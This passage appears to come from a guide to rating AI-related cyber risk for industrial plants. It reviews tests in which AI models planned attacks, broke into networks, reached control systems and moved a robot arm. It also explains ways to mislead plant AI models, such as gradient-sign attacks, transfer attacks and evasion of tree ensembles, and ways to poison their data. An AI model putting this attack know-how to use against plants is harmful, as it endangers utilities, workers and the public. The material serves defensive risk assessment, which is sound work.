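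The agencies judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. So the advisory is good evidence that people are trying to attack industrial equipment and can now build tools for it with less expertise, but weaker evidence of how often they could cause physical damage.

*AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes an earlier case that the firm calls the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment. At a municipal water utility, an AI identified, assessed and targeted industrial control systems on its own, so the attacker didn't have to know in advance that these systems were worth looking for. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) says that the expertise and effort OT required often discouraged hackers from targeting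 it in the past. An intruder who entered an office network to steal data might never have noticed the route to the pumps. If AI points it out, some ordinary intrusions will become attempts to attack the plant.

### What AI has managed in tests

Tests by security companies show more precisely which parts of an attack AI can do, and with how much help.

The security company Frenos tested how well ten unnamed models could plan attacks against industrial systems (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). Of its nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American one in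 5.2%.

The test left out the work of gathering information about the targets, which the models were given, and of carrying out the plan. However, Frenos guided the models with a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thought a better one could have improved their results. The success rate per attempt also understates what a patient attacker can achieve. At 36.2%, five independent attempts would produce at least one sound plan about 89% of the time. The attacker would still have to recognise which plan was sound, which takes some of the understanding that the AI was supposed to replace.

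**Entering an office network.** *The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026) tested 18 American and Chinese models as autonomous attackers on a realistic office network, with and without login credentials. It scored them from the network's logs rather than the models' own reports. Seventeen got in, but only Claude Mythos completed every stage of the intrusion. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that connects a model to tools and memory, closed the gap between Mythos and the rest. A plant therefore shouldn't be reassured that only one model passed a test.

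In October 2026, Booz Allen reported that AI models tested in an isolated industrial laboratory met every objective in eight scenarios and reached the control network from a compromised device at the network's edge in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). The models had not seen the systems before and found other ways forward when blocked. They also moved a robot arm within minutes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*).

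The 16 minutes don't include the time needed to compromise the first device. That could take months at a plant with a well-defended network edge, or almost no time at one with a forgotten remote login. Before applying the result to a real plant, assessors should also find out whether people approved any of the AI's actions and whether defenders were watching and free to disconnect it. An attacker who needs 16 minutes will finish before a security team that reads its logs days later can respond, but an automatic block may stop the attack in time.

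Eight successes out of eight is also a small sample. Even if the scenarios had been a random selection of plants, which they were not, the true success rate could be as low as 69% at 95% confidence. The result does show that AI can get from the edge of a network to moving machinery, which is reason enough to drop any rating based on the assumption that it can't.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises industrial security assessments and the company's three OT laboratories, and the trade site ExecutiveBiz notes that it introduced a product for diverting AI attackers alongside its ranking of models. A company that sells protection has more reason to publish a strikingly successful attack than a failed one, though this is no reason to reject the results.

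The security firm Forescout reported a harder test on 1 September 2026. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one WAGO controller and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model. They gave Claude the exploit, the second controller's internal software and a physical device to practise on.

Claude succeeded, but only with a great deal of help. A researcher had to steer it away from dead ends and explain parts of the controller's software. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. But once past the main obstacle, Claude produced two working variants in 12 minutes. When the researchers then tried to extend the attack, it permanently disabled the controller.

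Forescout concludes that, for now, attackers will probably prefer easier methods. Its test is therefore some evidence for a lower rating, but that evidence won't last, because the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are older than the frontier models, such as Mythos, discussed in the same report.

These results are stronger evidence about entering networks than about understanding a process, because moving a robot arm takes less knowledge than damaging a turbine in a way that its protection system won't prevent. Tests of process knowledge need realistic equipment, which is scarce. Anthropic, which develops Claude, worked with PNNL, a US national laboratory that had both the expertise and the physical systems for such tests. None of the published results concerns misleading a plant's own AI model. AI probably helps with this too, since much of the work is programming and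 the methods are public, but assessors can't apply the 90% or eight-out-of-eight figures to evasion or poisoning.

### Does AI change only the likelihood?

ETSI holds that AI mostly raises the likelihood of an attack, and even calls the impact "immutable irrespective of the mode of attack". If this is right, a plant can keep its existing estimates of an attack's consequences and revise only the likelihood.

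The part of the claim that concerns likelihood is convincing. ETSI observes that attackers who choose targets indiscriminately can accept a lower chance of success per attempt if AI lets them attack many more targets. Suppose there are 10,000 plants, and an attacker working by hand tries 20 of them and succeeds one time in ten. Each plant then has a 0.02% chance of being successfully attacked. If the same attacker uses AI to try 2,000 plants and succeeds one time in a hundred, that chance rises tenfold to 0.2%, even though each attempt is less likely to succeed.

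The half about impact is true almost by definition if "attack" means a completed physical event. It is less true of the broader entries that threat models usually contain, such as "intruder compromises a controller".

ETSI expects that AI may make it much harder to respond to attacks promptly. Many industrial consequences get worse with delay, and in the ISAGCA example an outage of more than seven days fell into the worst class. If an AI-assisted intruder keeps returning by new routes, a two-day outage may become a ten-day one.

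Attackers can also cause damage by accident. Forescout's researchers wanted to control their device and destroyed it instead. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may disrupt them. An AI agent told only to look around a network could therefore cause a shutdown that a careful human spy would have avoided, so reconnaissance can't be assumed to have almost no impact.

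AI may also change the mix of attacks within an entry such as "controller compromise". Suppose 90% of these compromises cause a stoppage costing $100,000 and 10% cause damage costing $2 million, for an average of $290,000. If AI makes the difficult attacks easier and the share causing damage rises to 30%, the average becomes $670,000. The recorded impact of $290,000 would then be less than half of what it should be, even though a stoppage and damage each cost the same as before.

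Finally, attackers may hit many plants at once. A utility that loses a dozen controllers can normally borrow engineers and order spares, but it will wait longer for both if fifty other utilities need them too.

ETSI's rule is a good default for narrowly defined events. For broad entries, assessors should either split the entry by outcome and adjust each likelihood, or keep it whole and revise the impact as well as the likelihood. Splitting is better because it shows which outcome has become more likely.

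### Does capability still separate one threat from another?

If AI supplies some of an attacker's skill, a rating based on skill should distinguish between threats less well than it used to. Suppose ten novices and one specialist each attack the same kind of plant. If the novices succeed 1% of the time and the specialist 50%, the specialist accounts for five out of six expected successes. Now suppose AI raises the novices' rate to 30% and the specialist's to 60%. The novices then account for five out of six, so a plant that had prepared mainly for the specialist would be focused on the less likely source of a successful attack.

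The real figures are unknown, but the direction fits the Siemens advisory, in which attackers needed less expertise than before, and the finding by Guru, Moix and Klein that technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk when attackers use AI. For exposed or weakly protected equipment, assessors should no longer lower their estimate of an attack's likelihood much because it requires skill. They should assume that anyone who wants to attack can get enough skill to do so.

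The plant then has to rank threats mainly by intent and access. Intent is hard to observe, although warnings about a sector, a conflict involving the country or a bitter dispute with a contractor are some evidence of it. Access is easier to assess because the plant can check it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, chief executive of the security firm OPSWAT, says that AI makes the problem more urgent but that the lesson is still to "stop giving attackers a path to the critical system".

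Attacker capability still helps separate likely threats from unlikely ones when an attack needs private knowledge, physical presence or several coordinated steps that must all work the first time. Most precise attacks through a plant's AI model are of this kind, unless the attacker is an insider. AI can't give an attacker the plant's private drawings, physical access to a sensor or knowledge of how the night shift responds to a particular alarm. Nor can it provide safe practice on equipment the attacker doesn't have. Forescout could lose a controller on a bench without serious consequences, but an attacker who makes the same mistake inside a plant has probably revealed the intrusion and may have lost the device needed for the real attack.

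### Evidence that should change the rating

Assessors should rate the three skills separately, so that news about one of them doesn't change ratings that depend on another.

| Evidence | Change to the rating |
|---|---|
| An official warning that attackers have tools for the plant's own type of controller | Raise it for attacks through that controller |
| AI succeeds against a monitored network whose defenders can respond | Raise it for intrusions generally |
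| AI misleads or poisons a realistic industrial model without an expert's help | Raise it for evasion or poisoning, whichever the test covered |
| Process drawings, model files or training data have leaked | Raise it for attacks that need that knowledge |
| The attack needs someone on site, or private knowledge that few people have | Lower it for outsiders, but not for staff and contractors |
| Current models fail on similar equipment, even with expert help and a good harness | Lower it until the next generation of models |
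| A new model scores higher on a general hacking test | Leave it alone unless the test resembles a step in the attack |

Evidence for a lower rating goes out of date faster than evidence for a higher one. Later attackers can repeat what AI has already done, but a failed attempt is evidence only about the models and harness used at the time. Booz Allen has already reissued its August ranking with tests of newer models. Each low rating should therefore include the date and the names of the models behind it, and the plant should review it at least every few months rather than wait for the next annual assessment.

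## How much do remote access and connected sensors raise the likelihood?

Exposure consists of paths, each leading from a starting point, such as the internet or a contractor's laptop, through intermediate steps to something the attacker can read or change. Writing down the whole path is more useful than noting only that "the historian is exposed." For example, if an assessor writes that "a contractor's password opens a remote session to a server that can write to the historian," readers can see where the plant could block the attack and that the likely result is poisoning.

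Every step on a path has to work, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. But an attacker needs only one path, so assessors combine paths by working out the chance that all of them fail and subtracting it from one:

P(at least one path succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack is 2% through a supplier's remote link, 1% through a cloud account and 0.5% through a sensor gateway. The total is about 3.5%. Closing the gateway path lowers it to 3.0%, while closing the supplier's link lowers it to 1.5%, so the worst path matters more than the number of paths. This calculation assumes the paths are independent. If the supplier's link and the cloud account share a password, an attacker who steals it can use both, and closing one leaves the other open.

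### The connections that AI adds

Connected sensors can create communication paths where a plant had none. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (IEC PAS 62443-1-6, 2025) explains how to apply the 62443 standards to the industrial internet of things (IIoT). It notes that IIoT devices bring functions into parts of a control system that previously had no external communications. One device may also combine functions that engineers used to keep in separate zones, and a cloud service may take over part of a job that a single device used to do.

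IEC advises owners to consider virtual as well as physical zones and conduits. For example, a gateway that reads a vibration sensor but can also reset a pump belongs in the pump's zone, even if the plant bought it as a sensor. For cloud functions, the specification's advice covers contracts as well as technical measures, because the plant and the cloud provider share responsibility for security.

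An AI system can add five kinds of connection.

| Connection | What an attacker who controls it can read | What they can change | What this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor gateway | Live readings from the machines behind it | Those readings, before they reach the historian or the model | Evasion, and poisoning if the plant later trains on the readings |
| Data feed to a cloud | Current and past readings, perhaps with maintenance records | The stored copy, if the account can write | Theft with read access; poisoning or evasion with write access |
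| Remote supplier access | Whatever the supplier's account can see | Settings, data and model files, sometimes controllers | Theft, evasion, poisoning and direct interference with the process |
| Prediction service | The model's answers | Only the attacker's own requests | Theft, and practice for a later evasion attack |
| Channel that delivers new models | The model file | The model itself | Theft, or replacing the model with a bad one |

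The likelihood of an attack depends more on whether a connection allows writing than on the type of connection. An attacker who can only read may steal the model and plan an attack, but still needs a way to alter readings, records or files to carry it out.

**Sensor gateways.** Many IIoT devices ship with default passwords and limited means of updating, according to *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*. Plants often delay updates because installing them can mean stopping production. The harm an attacker can do through a gateway depends on how much of the training data it supplies. A gateway that carries data from one of 40 similar sensors supplies only 2.5%, far below the 10% to 30% that was poisoned in most of the studies Grosse and colleagues reviewed, though some backdoors need much less. But if the plant trains a separate model for each machine, the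 same gateway may supply all of one model's training data.

**Cloud data feeds.** CISA distinguishes engineering data, such as network diagrams and control logic, from short-lived measurements such as pressure and flow. Engineering data stays valuable to an attacker for years. Measurements normally lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them, so a stolen model could reveal a plant's patterns of activity long after the readings are gone. A plant exposes much less useful information to an attacker if it sends the cloud only the readings a forecast needs and keeps its engineering data on site.

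**Remote supplier access** is usually the most powerful of the five, because technicians need permission to change a system in order to repair it. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that engineering firms, integrators and vendors often have trusted access to many plants and detailed documentation about them. Assessors should therefore rate a supplier's login by what it can change, regardless of their opinion of the supplier.

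An evasion attack that takes weeks of queries against a model that runs hourly can go much faster against a prediction service. A service that answers one request per second would answer 1,000 in about 17 minutes, and the attacker would not have to tamper with any live readings. Limiting the number of requests per user restores most of the delay.

An attacker who can replace the model file during delivery doesn't need to poison any data. Digital signatures let the plant reject a file that its supplier didn't sign, but they don't help if the attacker altered the model before the supplier signed it.

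### What internet scans have found

The scanning company Censys found about 134,000 hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, up about 4% from 129,000 in 2024 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). More than 80% of these hosts also ran an ordinary IT service, such as a web page or remote login, so an attacker might not need to understand the industrial protocol.

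An internet scan counts a host when something at a public internet address gives the expected response. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) reports 5,219 hosts worldwide that responded over EtherNet/IP, an industrial protocol, and identified themselves as Rockwell/Allen-Bradley devices. Nearly three quarters were in the United States.

Counts of exposed industrial devices depend heavily on the method. Cybersecurity Dive reported Censys's total for early 2026 as 138,000, but Censys (2026) later removed hosts that it judged were probably not real industrial devices. This reduced the total by only 3% but the apparent growth since 2024 by nearly half. An earlier Censys study, published as Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report*, found more than 40,000 exposed devices in the US. Over half used protocols for building controls, such as heating, and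 about 18,000 were more likely to be industrial. Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* used a much narrower scan and found 179 exposed devices.

About 70% of the exposed industrial hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, often behind cellular modems at remote sites. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that the registration data for these hosts points to the telephone company, so researchers can see a device but cannot find and warn its owner. Similarly, if a plant's security staff scan only the addresses registered to the company, they will miss a modem that a contractor fitted at a pumping station.

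Censys counted 267,915 internet addresses exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. Most ran general tools rather than industrial models. The largest group, 43% of the total, ran n8n, which people use to connect AI agents to other services. Of the n8n servers that reported a version, 76.1% ran one listed as affected by at least one critical vulnerability.

An n8n server could still matter to a plant because it stores the credentials for the services it connects. If an engineer uses one to pass historian data to a cloud model, an intruder on that server may gain access to both the historian and the model.

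Exposure can also change a lot between annual assessments. Six days after a January 2026 release of OpenClaw, an AI agent that users run on their own computers, Censys found two exposed control panels for it. By 7 April there were 85,478.

### Why a count of reachable devices is not a probability

To estimate likelihood from a count of exposed devices, assessors would also need to know how many of those devices were attacked, over what period, and how often similar devices that are not publicly reachable were attacked. The scans provide none of this information. In *CISA Alert*, written for Censys after attacks on US water utilities, Gartner (2026) gives counts for three makes of controller but says that exposure does not confirm that any host is a victim.

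An average over all exposed devices would be misleading because attackers concentrate on particular products. If attackers compromised 200 of 134,000 exposed industrial hosts in a year, the average likelihood would be 0.15% per host. But if all 200 were of one make with about 4,100 exposed devices, the likelihood would be nearly 5% for devices of that make and zero for the others. The attacks in 2026 were closer to this second pattern. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) warned in April of attacks on internet-facing devices, including Rockwell controllers, and the August advisory on Siemens controllers described attackers who found their targets with commercial scanning services.

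The FBI advisory is also relevant to AI because the attackers manipulated data on operators' screens. A model that reads the controller directly would still receive the true values if the attackers changed only the display, but if they changed the values in the controller, both the model and the operators would receive false values, and comparing their readings would not reveal the error. Assessors should find out where the data path to the model separates from the path to the operators' screens.

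An increase in the number of exposed devices doesn't necessarily raise the risk to any one plant. If attackers could carry out only a fixed number of attacks, each device would be less likely to be attacked as more became exposed. AI makes that limit less reliable because it lets the same people attempt more attacks.

The scans also miss many important attack paths, so a plant that appears in no scan may still have a badly exposed model. A scan can find a login page, but not a stolen password that opens it or a cloud account with permission to change a plant's training data.

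### How many incidents involve remote access?

In a SANS Institute survey of 330 industrial security professionals, 22% said their organisation had suffered an incident in its industrial systems in the past year, and half of those incidents involved unauthorised external access (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*).

The survey describes remote access as the weakest link, but its estimate of the share is imprecise. Only about 73 respondents had suffered an incident, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could be from about 38% to 62%. Respondents could also tick several types of incident, so the shares add up to 241%. Unauthorised access by an outsider is also a broader category than misuse of a remote-access link, because it could include someone who broke into the office network and moved from there into industrial systems.

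Even if half of incidents do come through external access, removing all such access would cut the yearly share of organisations with an incident from 22% to about 11% at most, and only if attackers didn't switch to other methods. That would be well worth having, but each band in ISAGCA's likelihood scale spans at least a factor of ten, so halving the likelihood often wouldn't move a threat into a lower band.

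This limit applies to the average organisation and to incidents of all kinds. The effect can be far larger for a particular attack on a particular model. For example, if a plant's training data can be altered only through a supplier's remote account, removing that account's write permission eliminates almost all of the likelihood that the data will be altered.

*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the share of organisations with an incident rose from 22% to 34% in the 2026 survey. Respondents most often cited ransomware and the compromise of credentials shared between office and plant, at 31% each. The shared credentials suggest that a plant with a well-guarded remote link can still be exposed if the link's password is also used for an office account such as email.

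The equipment that guards a link can also have flaws. *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026), written for Dragos, reports an 11% rise in industrial ransomware and links the most active groups to flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls, which connect a network to the internet. Routing all access through a firewall therefore lowers the likelihood rating only if somebody updates the firewall promptly.

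Intruders often have time to use what they find. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that organisations in the 2026 survey detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours. In many of the other cases, intruders would have enough time to copy a model, though slow poisoning or a long series of queries to a model that runs hourly could take weeks.

Many plants would struggle to list their remote access points. In 2025, 31% of respondents had no formal central inventory of them, or no inventory at all. No more than 13% had fully implemented session recording, real-time approval of sessions, or controls that recognise industrial protocols and devices. 58% reported gaps in monitoring cloud-connected systems, and only 13% had fully integrated that monitoring. Christopher points out that a cloud may have direct and persistent access to the plant's network.

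### Four ways to connect a model

The same forecasting model can be much more or less exposed depending on where it runs and what the connection permits.

| Design | Who could alter what the model sees | Who could use the AI system to reach the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way cloud control | Anyone who controls the data feed or the cloud account | Anyone who controls the cloud account |
| Buffer zone between plant and office | Anyone who controls the copy of the data in the zone | An intruder who gets through the zone's inner side |
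| One-way export | Someone inside the plant, or anyone who can change the data after export | Nobody through the export link itself |
| On-site model | Someone on the plant's network or with files to load | Someone who has already reached the AI server |

**Two-way cloud control** is the most exposed arrangement. The cloud service receives readings and sends back settings, so an attacker who takes over the account can send bad settings directly, without having to mislead the model. The plant should have a local controller that rejects values outside fixed limits, whoever sends them. CISA advises owners to limit how much AI actively controls a plant without a human in the loop, and to keep a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation.

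The fallback needs testing. In the 2026 survey, only 15% of respondents said their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. Losing a cloud model is usually less serious than losing all central control, but operators who can't run the plant without the model will hesitate to disconnect it during an attack.

**A buffer zone**, or demilitarised zone, is a small network between the plant and the office. The historian sends a copy of its data to a server in the zone, and the AI system reads that copy. No office computer connects to the plant directly. This separation is valuable because attackers often start in the office. CPO Magazine's *When IT Becomes the Threat* covers a SANS survey in which 58% of respondents identified IT compromises as a leading way into industrial systems. An attacker in the zone can still falsify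 the copy, but the plant keeps the original and can compare the two before it trains a model.

Plant networks are often less separated than their diagrams suggest. Kovacs (2026), in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, reports Forescout research that found industrial devices often share network segments with other company equipment. CISA wants owners to route any new connection for an AI system through the existing buffer zone or jump host, a guarded computer that every remote session has to pass through. If a supplier asks for a separate link for convenience, that link would bypass the plant's main barrier.

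**One-way export** follows CISA's advice to push data out without giving the AI system standing access. How well it protects the plant depends on how the plant enforces it. In an ordinary push connection, the plant's computer starts the exchange, but replies can come back over the same connection, and flawed software on the plant's side could accept something harmful. A data diode prevents this by physically passing data in only one direction.

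Even when a plant exports its sensor data one way, the forecasts still have to get back to it. If a maintenance planner reads them in an email, an attacker in the cloud can give bad advice but can't operate a machine. If the plant also downloads a new model every month, that download is a return path, which assessors have to rate separately. One-way export therefore works well for maintenance forecasts but is a poor fit for automatic control, which needs a return path to the machines.

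An on-site model keeps sensor readings inside the plant and continues to work if the internet connection fails. CISA suggests asking vendors whether their products can run this way, or at least without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. But location is only part of a model's exposure. An on-site model may have been trained elsewhere, and its supplier may insist on a permanent remote session for maintenance. That session could make it more dangerous to the plant than a cloud model that receives data through a one-way data diode.

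One-way export is probably the best choice for a model that only gives advice, if the plant is willing to share the data, because exposure is low and it needs little maintenance. If the model affects control, an on-site system behind a buffer zone is better, with supplier access switched on only during approved work.

### What an air gap leaves open

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between the plant and the outside world. It blocks opportunistic attackers who search for exposed devices and makes it much harder to query a model repeatedly from a distance, but it leaves four kinds of path open to attackers.

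An air-gapped plant that uses AI may depend on removable media more than other plants do, because somebody has to carry training data out and new models in. Removable media were a route in 37% of compromises, close behind IT systems at 41%, according to Security Magazine's report on a 2022 SANS survey. The plant can reduce the risk by checking files on a separate computer first, but a malware scanner won't detect that someone has trained a model to ignore a failing bearing.

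Maintenance laptops can also carry malware across the air gap. A technician may connect the same laptop to a hotel network one day and a turbine controller the next. In the same survey, 35% of respondents who had suffered a breach said an engineering workstation was an initial point of infection. Plants can remove most of this risk by keeping a laptop on site for contractors to borrow, though they then have to keep its software up to date.

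An employee who edits maintenance records has the same access with or without an internet connection, so an air gap should not lower the likelihood rating for that insider attack.

Finally, a person standing next to a machine may be able to tamper with a sensor by changing what it measures, so that it accurately reports a false condition. Encryption and passwords can't detect this because nobody has altered the message. The attacker needs physical access and enough knowledge to produce a plausible reading, and normally affects only the sensors within reach. A second sensor that measures something different makes the attack harder. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sources, such as a separate temperature or voltage reading or their own senses.

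### When to raise or lower the exposure rating

The strongest reason to raise the rating is a tested path that gives write access. If an outsider can reach a gateway, controller or model store without logging in, assessors should treat an attempt within the year as close to certain and concentrate on what it could achieve. A reachable login page is less serious, but the risk rises if office and plant share passwords, several technicians use one supplier account, or attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the product. Assessors should also raise the rating on the day a warning appears about the plant's make of controller.

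Claims of low exposure need testing, because a network diagram shows the intended design, which may differ from what was built. Assessors can get better evidence by comparing the list of remote access points with the firewall's records, searching for modems on mobile networks, and having a test team try to reach the plant from the cloud account. If the team fails after a serious attempt, assessors can lower the rating for that path, but not for paths the team didn't try.

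Good control of remote sessions also justifies a lower rating. The SANS Institute lists session recording, access tied to particular devices and real-time approval among the advanced controls that most organisations lack. Time limits help against attackers looking for an open connection, because a link open for four hours a month is available only about 0.5% of the time. They help much less against someone who has taken over the supplier's account, who can wait for the next maintenance visit.

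National totals should hardly affect a plant's rating. If Censys reports another 63% rise in exposed AI software, a plant whose own connections haven't changed has no reason to rate itself more exposed. But the plant should check again for tools its engineers installed without telling anyone, and repeat the check whenever a supplier adds an AI feature to equipment the plant already owns.

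## Which kinds of model are easiest to mislead through sensor data and images?

An attacker who can alter sensor readings or images before they reach a model still has to work out which alterations will change the output. How hard this is often depends more on how many inputs the attacker controls than on the kind of model. A common rule of thumb, that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) is easy to mislead and older methods are hard to mislead, is too simple because some older kinds of model are also easy to mislead.

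### How small changes add up

A model calculates its output from its inputs, so anyone who knows the calculation can find the changes that affect it most. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Starting from a genuine input *x*, which the model *c* classifies correctly, the attacker looks for an altered input *x′* that solves:

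minimise d(*x*, *x′*) subject to c(*x′*) ≠ c(*x*)

The attacker looks for the smallest change to the input that produces a different answer. The function *d* measures the size of that change. It can count the altered readings, which suits an attacker who fully controls a few sensors. It can also take the largest change to any single reading, which suits an attacker at a gateway who can alter every reading slightly and wants none of them to look odd.

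A linear model, which multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results, shows why tiny changes to readings can be enough to mislead a model. Suppose the model uses 100 readings, scaled so that each normally varies by about 1 (its standard deviation). Half the weights are +0.1 and half are −0.1, and the model raises an alarm if the total is above zero. A failing bearing gives a total of 0.4.

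The attacker lowers every reading with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every reading with a negative weight by 0.05, which is no more than a twentieth of any reading's normal variation. Each change lowers the total by only 0.005, but all 100 together lower it by 0.5 to −0.1, so there is no alarm.

Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out. If each reading rose or fell by 0.05 at random, the total would typically change by about 0.05, a tenth as much as with chosen changes. A model can therefore cope well with noisy sensors and still be easy to mislead. The gap widens as inputs are added, because the effect of chosen changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random ones grows with its square root. With a million equally weighted pixels, chosen changes would have about 1,000 times the effect of random ones.

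The attacker loses most of this advantage if they control only a few inputs. An attacker controlling four of the 100 sensors would have to move each reading by more than one standard deviation to silence the alarm.

A deep network is not linear overall, but it often behaves almost linearly when its inputs change only slightly. A standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, relies on this. Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023), in *DODEM*, give its formula as:

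*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the model's error and ∇ₓL is its gradient, which has one slope for each input. The sign keeps only the direction of each slope, up or down, and ε sets the size of the change. The linear example works the same way. A stronger version, the basic iterative method, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one.

Near-linearity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kantchelian and colleagues found that tree-based models, which are extremely non-linear, were even easier to evade than a neural network.

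### How an attack transfers from one model to another

Changes that mislead a substitute model often mislead the real one too, because models trained for the same task tend to pick up similar patterns.

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, measured how easily sensor data can mislead three models that predict how long an engine will last. One was a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for local patterns, and the other two were recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU), which process readings in order. They used NASA's simulated turbofan data, with 14 sensors whose readings vary, and tested 37 engines.

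On unaltered data, the GRU's typical error was 5.8. An iterative white-box attack raised it to about 31. Attacks built on the CNN and the LSTM instead raised the GRU's error to 24 and 19, respectively. These transferred attacks therefore caused about 70% and about half of the extra error that the white-box attack did, without using the GRU's parameters.

However, all three models were trained on the same data, which a real attacker might not have. Keeping the data secret is still not a dependable defence, because Gungor and colleagues found that attacks built on a substitute model misled their target more when the substitute was trained on a different dataset than when it was trained on the same one.

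Attacks also transfer between different kinds of model. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attacks built on deep learning models for tabular data also worked on tree-based models, though success varied widely. A threat model should therefore treat black-box attacks as less reliable than white-box attacks, but still capable of causing harm.

### The models that plants use

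| Class of model | Typical use | How an attacker can mislead it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Simple forecasts, such as energy demand | Many small changes that all push the total the same way | Engineers can calculate the worst case exactly |
| Tree ensemble | Classifying faults or detecting intrusions | Moving readings just past the thresholds that the trees use | The output has no slope to follow, so the attacker has to search |
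| Deep network for time series | Predicting when a machine will fail | Small changes spread over many sensors and moments | The false readings have to stay believable for days or weeks |
| Deep network for images | Inspecting products for defects | Slight changes to a very large number of pixels | The attacker needs the camera's data link, or control of what it films |
| Autoencoder | Flagging abnormal readings | Making abnormal readings resemble normal operation | Sensors that the attacker doesn't control may contradict the false ones |
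| Model tied to physical equations | Finding leaks, checking sensors | False readings that satisfy the equations | The attacker has to alter every related reading consistently |

High accuracy in normal use is weak evidence that a model will resist attack. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* describes a model that diagnoses faults in rotating machinery and was 99.98% accurate on a standard dataset. Inspection models with similarly high scores have failed almost completely under attack.

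### What happens to failure forecasts and inspection cameras

In the turbofan experiment, the iterative attack made the typical error of all three networks about five times as large. For one engine, the GRU's forecast stayed almost constant for 129 operating cycles while the engine wore out. A maintenance planner relying on that forecast would probably not have scheduled any work on the engine.

The attacker in the experiment had the advantage of knowing the model's parameters and being able to alter every sensor. Forecast errors in either direction also counted as success, and some made engines appear closer to failure than they were. Those errors can lead to expensive, unnecessary maintenance, but a saboteur who wants a breakdown needs the engine to appear further from failure than it is. A fivefold increase in error therefore doesn't mean that a hidden failure is five times as likely.

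Mode and Hoque considered their alterations stealthy but did not test them against a detector. Gungor and colleagues later tested detectors on attacks against the same family of NASA data. Their better detector, which looks for readings unlike their neighbours, achieved an average F2 score of 89%, a measure that gives extra weight to catching attacks. So software may be able to detect small changes that an operator would miss, but they did not test the detector against an attacker who was also trying to deceive it.

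In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects for inspection cameras. They tested models that look for defects in images, including images from MVTec AD, a widely used collection of industrial products. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defective item a higher defect score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 50%.

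On MVTec AD, seven standard models scored between 98.0% and 99.9% on unaltered images. A white-box attack that changed each pixel by at most about 3% of its brightness range reduced those scores to between 0% and 13.7%. Scores this far below 50% mean the attack had almost reversed the ranking, so the models usually rated good items as more likely to be defective than items with real defects.

This is strong evidence that image models are easy to mislead once an attacker has the model and can edit the images digitally. It is much weaker evidence about someone who can only change the product or the lighting, because that person can't set individual pixels. Editing the pictures of good items would also make the system reject many of them, which staff would notice, so an attacker who wants bad products to pass would leave those pictures alone.

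### Are tree ensembles safer?

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of tests, such as whether vibration exceeds 4 mm/s. A tree ensemble combines the answers of many trees. A random forest averages the answers of trees that were trained separately. In boosting, the method used by XGBoost, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Small changes to sensor readings can mislead tree-based models. The argument for trusting these models is that their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to find an effective change. For example, a tree with a threshold just below 4.1 mm/s gives the same output at 4.1 as at 7. But a slight change to a reading of 4.1 is enough to cross the threshold, and an attacker who finds enough such changes can alter the trees' combined answer. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that this search is NP-complete,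 which means that no known method is fast in every case, but ordinary optimisation software solved it for their models.

One study compared seven models that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s, starting from 100 images that every model classified correctly. The random forest and the boosted trees were among the most accurate models, but the smallest changes were enough to fool them under all four measures of size. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the trees, because the researchers could find the smallest possible change for them but only an approximation for the neural network. The network was also tiny by current standards. Still, the result shows that tree models aren't safe just because they aren't deep networks.

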